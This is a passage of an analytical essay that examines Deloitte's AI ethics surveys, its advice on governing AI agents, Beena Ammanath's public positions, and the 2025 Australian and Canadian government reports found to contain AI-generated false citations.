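Deloitte's annual surveys on ethics come from a different unit, Technology Trust Ethics. Deloitte's *Leadership, governance and workforce decision-making about ethical AI* places the unit in the Purpose and DEI Office of the US business. Ammanath led both Technology Trust Ethics and the institute.

The unit surveyed 1,848 business and technical professionals in April and May 2024 for the third edition of Deloitte's *State of Ethics and Trust in Technology* (2024). All developed, managed or used emerging technologies, and most worked for companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. North Americans made up 71% of the sample, and 44% of respondents worked in technology, media or telecommunications. Because many respondents were ordinary professionals rather than senior leaders, the results can't be combined with the institute's to show a trend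 over time.

Of the professionals surveyed in 2024, 47% said their company had defined ethical standards for developing emerging technologies, and the rest said no or weren't sure. Only 26% said their company had a chief ethics officer or someone similar, almost the same as in 2022 and 2023. When Deloitte asked for the most important reason to have ethical policies, 34% chose compliance with regulations and only 3% chose revenue growth, although Deloitte had promised in 2020 that its framework would help companies win customers.

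The respondents also ranked seven principles, and 78% put "safe and secure" in their top three. The principles closely match the six headings of Deloitte's framework, with responsibility and accountability separated. The ranking is evidence that people in business find the headings meaningful, but not that using them prevents harm. Similarly, 70% of those who answered said ethics training had changed their behaviour, but nobody observed whether it had.

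Sampling error matters for some of the smaller groups. Deloitte warns that trust in employers' messages about ethics is falling among young people, with agreement in Generation Z down from 81% to 65% in 2024. But the 2024 figure is based on 17 people, so its margin of error is about 23 percentage points either way. The fall among millennials, from 87% to 77%, is much more reliable because 608 of them answered.

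The headline finding in Deloitte's *Many Executives Uncertain if Their Organizations Have Ethical Standards for Generative AI* (2023) was that 56% of respondents didn't know or were unsure whether their organizations had such standards. FM magazine's *Employees ‘unsure’ of company ethics guidelines for AI* describes the same 56% as people whose company had no specific guidance or who weren't aware of any. The first description suggests poor communication, whereas the second means that many companies may have had no rules. A year later, 27% said they had principles specific to generative AI, but this doesn't show that the rest had no rules, because a company could also apply its general AI principles.

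Technology Trust Ethics followed the 2024 survey with a short poll of 100 US executives that June. According to Deloitte's *C-level leaders prioritize ethical decision making*, an independent research company ran the poll online. The method notes of the larger surveys don't include this detail. With 100 respondents, the sampling error can reach ten percentage points.

In a separate project, Deloitte Consulting surveyed about 37,000 workers, rather than leaders, between August and October 2025 for Deloitte's *TrustID Workforce AI Report* (2025). This period overlapped with the fieldwork for the institute's 2026 edition. Asking leaders and workers at the same companies the same questions about controls would be a better test than either survey alone.

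### Advice for boards and executives

Several parts of Deloitte advise company boards. Its Center for Board Effectiveness, for example, published *How boards are using AI today*, which is about directors' own use of AI. The institute's intended readers include board members, and the 2026 survey report contains advice they could use.

Deloitte recommends that companies start with lower-risk uses of agents and define which decisions an agent may make alone and which need a person's approval. It also recommends monitoring agents in real time and recording the full chain of their actions. These measures supply some of the human oversight missing from Ammanath's nine qualities. A director could ask management for one agent's log and list of permitted decisions, and would learn more from them than from a claim of maturity.

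The evidence for the advice is weaker. Deloitte says that companies get "significantly greater business value" when senior leaders actively shape AI governance, but the report gives no figures for this. Even figures showing a link would not show that governance caused the better results, because well-run companies might simply have both.

Deloitte also sells help with the problems its surveys describe. On the web page for *The State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), an invitation to "Start your Agentic Journey with Deloitte" appears between the findings and the methodology. A low score for agent governance suits that business. But Deloitte also published results that are awkward for a seller of AI projects. While 74% of the organisations hoped AI would increase their revenue, only 20% said it was already doing so.

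## Ammanath's public positions, Deloitte's interests and Deloitte's own errors

Ammanath's recent public statements are mostly about AI agents. In show notes for its *AI-First Podcast*, the cloud storage company Box describes a conversation with her about the move from AI that assists people to agents that act on their behalf, and about the role of governance in trust. Because Box wrote the notes, they are better evidence of what she discussed than of what she thinks. Deloitte's January 2026 survey report, which she co-wrote, is clearer evidence of her views. One section of its advice is headed "Build governance before scale".

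Andy Bayiates, in an article for Deloitte that cites the survey report, says this would involve leaders from IT, legal, compliance and the business units working together to set policies, monitor the agents' performance and handle problems that staff escalate. A company that deploys agents widely before doing this risks expensive mistakes and could lose the competitive advantage it wanted from them. Bayiates is advising companies on how fast to deploy agents, and assumes they will want them.

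Ammanath speaks about AI's effect on jobs in general terms. In an undated profile on the website of The Female Quotient, a women's business network, she expects "a decades-long reorganization of how we work". In 2020 she told Vizard that the main goal of AI was to augment people rather than replace them. Both could be true, since employers can augment some workers and dismiss others, but neither statement indicates how many workers would be in each group.

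Ammanath's older positions are easiest to see in the design of *Trustworthy AI*. She gives fairness one chapter in nine because she thinks AI ethics covers much more than bias. The fictional company in the book makes machine parts rather than software, which fits her view that every organisation using AI is responsible for it. She also wants people to be accountable for what a system does.

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Ammanath's subject has changed more than her opinions. She used to talk about software that helps staff decide, and now talks about agents, which take actions themselves. Her advice to sort out responsibility before deployment applies to both, but it is harder to follow with an agent, because the person it acts for may see only the result.

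### A forecast from 2020

According to Vizard, Ammanath also said in June 2020 that AI was unlikely to automate a process from end to end without human guidance "any time soon". She gave no date, so the forecast can only be tested loosely.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for. Its score is the share of projects in which reviewers judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Ammanath's forecast therefore held for a little over five years and became outdated over about the next year.

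OpenAI's figures for its own research staff support the same conclusion. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

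Many business processes join several tasks of this size. Suppose an agent has to complete three in a row, each with a 46% chance of success and no chance to repair a mistake. It would finish the process about 10% of the time (0.46³ ≈ 0.097). Even at 79% per task, it would finish only about half the time (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). This is only a rough guide, because real agents can retry and their failures are not independent of each other. But it suggests why a company could still need someone to check an agent that regularly does impressive work, and why Ammanath's advice to keep people involved has held up better than her forecast.

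### General AI and long-term risk

In the preface to *Trustworthy AI*, Ammanath sets aside "highly speculative fears about an imagined general AI" to focus on the decisions that businesses face now. General AI usually means a system that could do almost any intellectual work a person can.

This choice is reasonable. Lenders and employers already use models that can produce unfair decisions, and the executives who buy those models can test or refuse them, but they have little say in what an AI laboratory trains next. A manufacturer's operations chief might read 150 pages about human extinction, agree with all of it, and still not know what to do at work.

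One objection is that buyers have more influence than this suggests. They choose between suppliers, decide which accounts and systems an agent can reach, and help fund the next model. An executive who has learned to see the larger risks as fantasy is less likely to ask a supplier how it tests for them.

Ammanath's own reasoning also counts against the preface. She tells companies to consider how bad an error would be as well as how often it happens, and illustrates this with a delivery robot on railway tracks. The same reasoning applies to AI as a whole, where a low probability isn't a sufficient reason to ignore a very large harm. The word "imagined" was also easier to defend in 2022 than it is now. A model that can do two in five freelance projects may not be general AI, but it is much closer to it than a pedestrian detector is.

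A business book can reasonably leave long-term risk to other writers to stay short, but calling the fears "highly speculative" also judges the risk itself. Deloitte has since bought the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, gaining some expertise on catastrophic risk, and could now give its clients a fuller answer.

### What shaped Deloitte's public voice

Deloitte has a large financial interest in the adoption of AI. It said it would invest $3 billion in generative AI through its 2030 fiscal year, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. Its consulting business is a leading partner of Amazon Web Services and the software company SAP, according to CRN's *Deloitte CEO On 2026 AI Plans, Removing AI ‘Fear’ And AWS Partnership*. It also sells AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems or the controls around them.

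Deloitte's *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage*, a paper on scaling up Google's Gemini Enterprise and similar agent platforms, cites the institute's finding that 60% of employees have access to approved AI tools. The paper argues that these platforms spread access faster than organisations can build trust, skills and governance. This may well be right, but it also gives organisations that buy such a platform a reason to hire Deloitte.

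A firm with Deloitte's investments and alliances does best when clients worry about AI enough to pay for help but not so much that they stop buying AI. Ammanath's message, that companies should go ahead with AI once they have proper governance, suits the firm. The investments and alliances are on record, but their influence on her message is an inference. Ammanath came to Deloitte from corporate data work, and people with that background tend to see a faulty system as something to test and repair, so she might have written much the same book at Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

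The augmentation argument is just as hard to trace to one cause. Salzetti, the head of Deloitte Consulting, told CRN that machines free people to do "the things that they are uniquely capable of", which is close to what Ammanath said in 2020. Either Deloitte has settled on a message, or both are repeating what most of the industry says.

Deloitte has well-documented ties to the World Economic Forum, which brings together large companies and governments. The Forum's head of AI wrote the foreword to Ammanath's book, and the Forum's website has a profile of her. These ties don't show that the Forum changed anything in the book.

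Two reports that Deloitte delivered to governments in 2025 are better evidence of how seriously it takes its own advice, because following that advice in preparing them would have taken the firm more time.

### The Australian welfare report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software behind automated penalties in the welfare system. The fee was A$440,000, or about US$290,000. The department published Deloitte's 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, on its website that month.

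Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that Deloitte had credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there, with a book he had never heard of. He told the Associated Press (2025) that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

The Australian Financial Review contacted the department and Deloitte on 22 August. Its enquiry, included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025), lists two non-existent books attributed to Crawford, one of them cited on five pages. It also lists a journal article that didn't seem to exist and a real article under the wrong title. Deloitte had told the department that the errors were confined to footnotes and references, but the report also contained an invented quotation from a judge in a passage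 on a leading case about "robodebt", the government's unlawful automated debt scheme. Rudge thought this the most serious error because the department had paid for what was in effect an audit of its compliance with the law.

Deloitte explained itself in a letter of 2 September, released in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). It said that at the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI tool, for two "publishing related tasks". They had used AI to shorten a summary of the robodebt case, and had given it the source list and draft citations to complete in the required style. Deloitte said everyone on the team had been trained to check AI output against the sources, and a review had caught some of the errors but missed others.

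This is a believable explanation for the books, because Crawford had published blog posts with similar titles, and a language model told to "complete" a citation could easily turn a post into a book with a publisher and page numbers. It is less convincing as an account of the research. Rudge pointed out in HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* that the corrected report in places replaced a single invented reference with five or more real ones. He took this to mean that the original claims were not based on any particular source.

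Deloitte also used AI in ways the client department hadn't approved. After Deloitte set out the risks in a proposal, the department had agreed to a tool on its own computer system for analysing software code, but not to the use of AI for citations or legal summaries. Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that the client knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, replied that "at no point" had Deloitte told it that generative AI was responsible. Deloitte withdrew the claim on 12 September, according to HRD.

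The disclosure in the corrected report is easy to misread because it covers only the AI tool that the client had approved. Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte had admitted using a system called Azure OpenAI to help create the report. But in its letter of 26 September to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte said it had added a note on the agreed tool, which was for analysing code. By Deloitte's own account, the errors came from other tools, which the corrected report does not disclose.

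Deloitte has also given two accounts of its checks. In September it said that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies. On 14 October its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy Deloitte's controls. If staff followed the process and still missed a made-up quotation attributed to a judge, the process is too weak, but if they skipped it, the firm needs a way to detect that.

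Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, because of the errors and because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the instalment, about 22% of the total fee. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, had called for a full refund. Deloitte and the department said the findings and recommendations still stood.

### The Newfoundland and Labrador health plan

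The Canadian report cost far more, at nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte wrote the 526-page plan for staffing the health service of Newfoundland and Labrador, and the provincial government published it in May 2025. On 22 November The Independent, a local news site, revealed in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four of the research papers cited in the plan did not exist or appeared not to.

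The site's reporter, Justin Brake, had asked the supposed authors about the citations. Deloitte had cited a study of a retention programme for rural nurses to support the claim that financial incentives save money in the long run. Martha MacLeod, named as one of its authors, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named on a paper about local recruitment, said the paper "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

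Deloitte Canada replied four days after the story. According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, an unnamed spokesperson said that AI had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations" and had not written the report. The firm said it would correct the citations and that it stood by its recommendations. It did not answer questions about a refund, and no refund had been reported by August 2026.

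The defence works better for some parts of the plan than for others. The health department said in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) that the lasting value of the work was a model for forecasting staff numbers, and that the false citations did not affect it. That is reasonable, because a forecast depends on data about staff and patients. But Deloitte supported its claim that incentives save money with a study that nobody had carried out. The claim may still be true, but a minister deciding how much to spend on bonuses would need another source for it.

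Chris Bruce, a resident of the province, complained to its accounting regulator. He called the use of AI to supply citations "a very backwards way to do research", because researchers should read the literature first and then draw conclusions. The regulator opened an investigation, as reported in The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. In May 2026 it told Bruce that it had no jurisdiction. The province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and the regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm. Bruce said the plan used just the name "Deloitte" and didn't show until the last page that this wasn't the accounting firm.

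Emails that Brake obtained show that the government had also consulted Deloitte on its reply to his first questions, and that Deloitte asked for "a small edit". The department says it only wanted to confirm the timetable for checking the citations. The health minister was unhappy with the draft and wrote her own.

### Deloitte's advice and its own practice

Both reports failed first on reliability, one of Ammanath's nine qualities. Deloitte's framework asks that an AI system be at least as dependable as the staff it supports, and a junior consultant might put the wrong year in a footnote but would seldom invent a book and cite it on five pages.

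Both also failed on transparency. The Australian client didn't know that Deloitte had used AI on the citations, and the Canadian plan was still online in November 2025 without any mention of AI. Accountability was better in Australia, where the chief executive signed an apology and the firm refunded some of the money. HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* adds that the partner in charge was leaving and that Deloitte had promised disciplinary measures. In Canada, Deloitte issued a public statement with no name on it.

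No one has reported a fairness or privacy problem in either case. Deloitte runs MyAssist in a private cloud to keep clients' information confidential, but it missed false statements in the tool's output. This supports Ammanath's view that AI ethics involves more than bias.

The Australian case also exposes a difficulty with her procedure, which starts by asking which qualities matter for a particular use. The risk in formatting the footnotes came from the document they were in. The same tool could tidy the references in an internal newsletter and do no harm, much as a detector can be good enough for a stadium but not for a car. A manager who considered only the task would have misjudged the risk, and Deloitte's phrase "publishing related tasks" suggests that its staff saw the job as harmless.

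In 2020 Deloitte's American firm said it applied its framework to itself through training and project reviews. The Australian firm, which is legally separate, had training that covered the exact mistake its staff later made. But it lacked a mandatory check, such as withholding a report until someone had attached a copy of every source. Deloitte now advises leaders to define what counts as adequate evidence for a decision before they use AI. Doing so would have helped in both cases.

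Deloitte has said little about what it changed afterwards. Staff checked the citations in the corrected Australian report by hand, under the direction of the firm's chief risk officer. Deloitte Canada said it was committed to "continually evolving" its governance but named no new controls. The national firms issued all the explanations and apologies, and neither Ammanath nor the institute appears in them.

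Deloitte's clients have made more specific changes. Australian officials told the large consultancies that they would have to disclose their use of generative AI on government contracts. By December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Newfoundland and Labrador introduced new tender templates and submission forms on 15 January 2026, as Canadian Accountant reported. Canada's federal employment department kept a separate Deloitte contract due to run until July 2026. The department told the news site paNOW that its contracts for reports set conditions on contractors' use of AI, and that it would act if Deloitte broke them.
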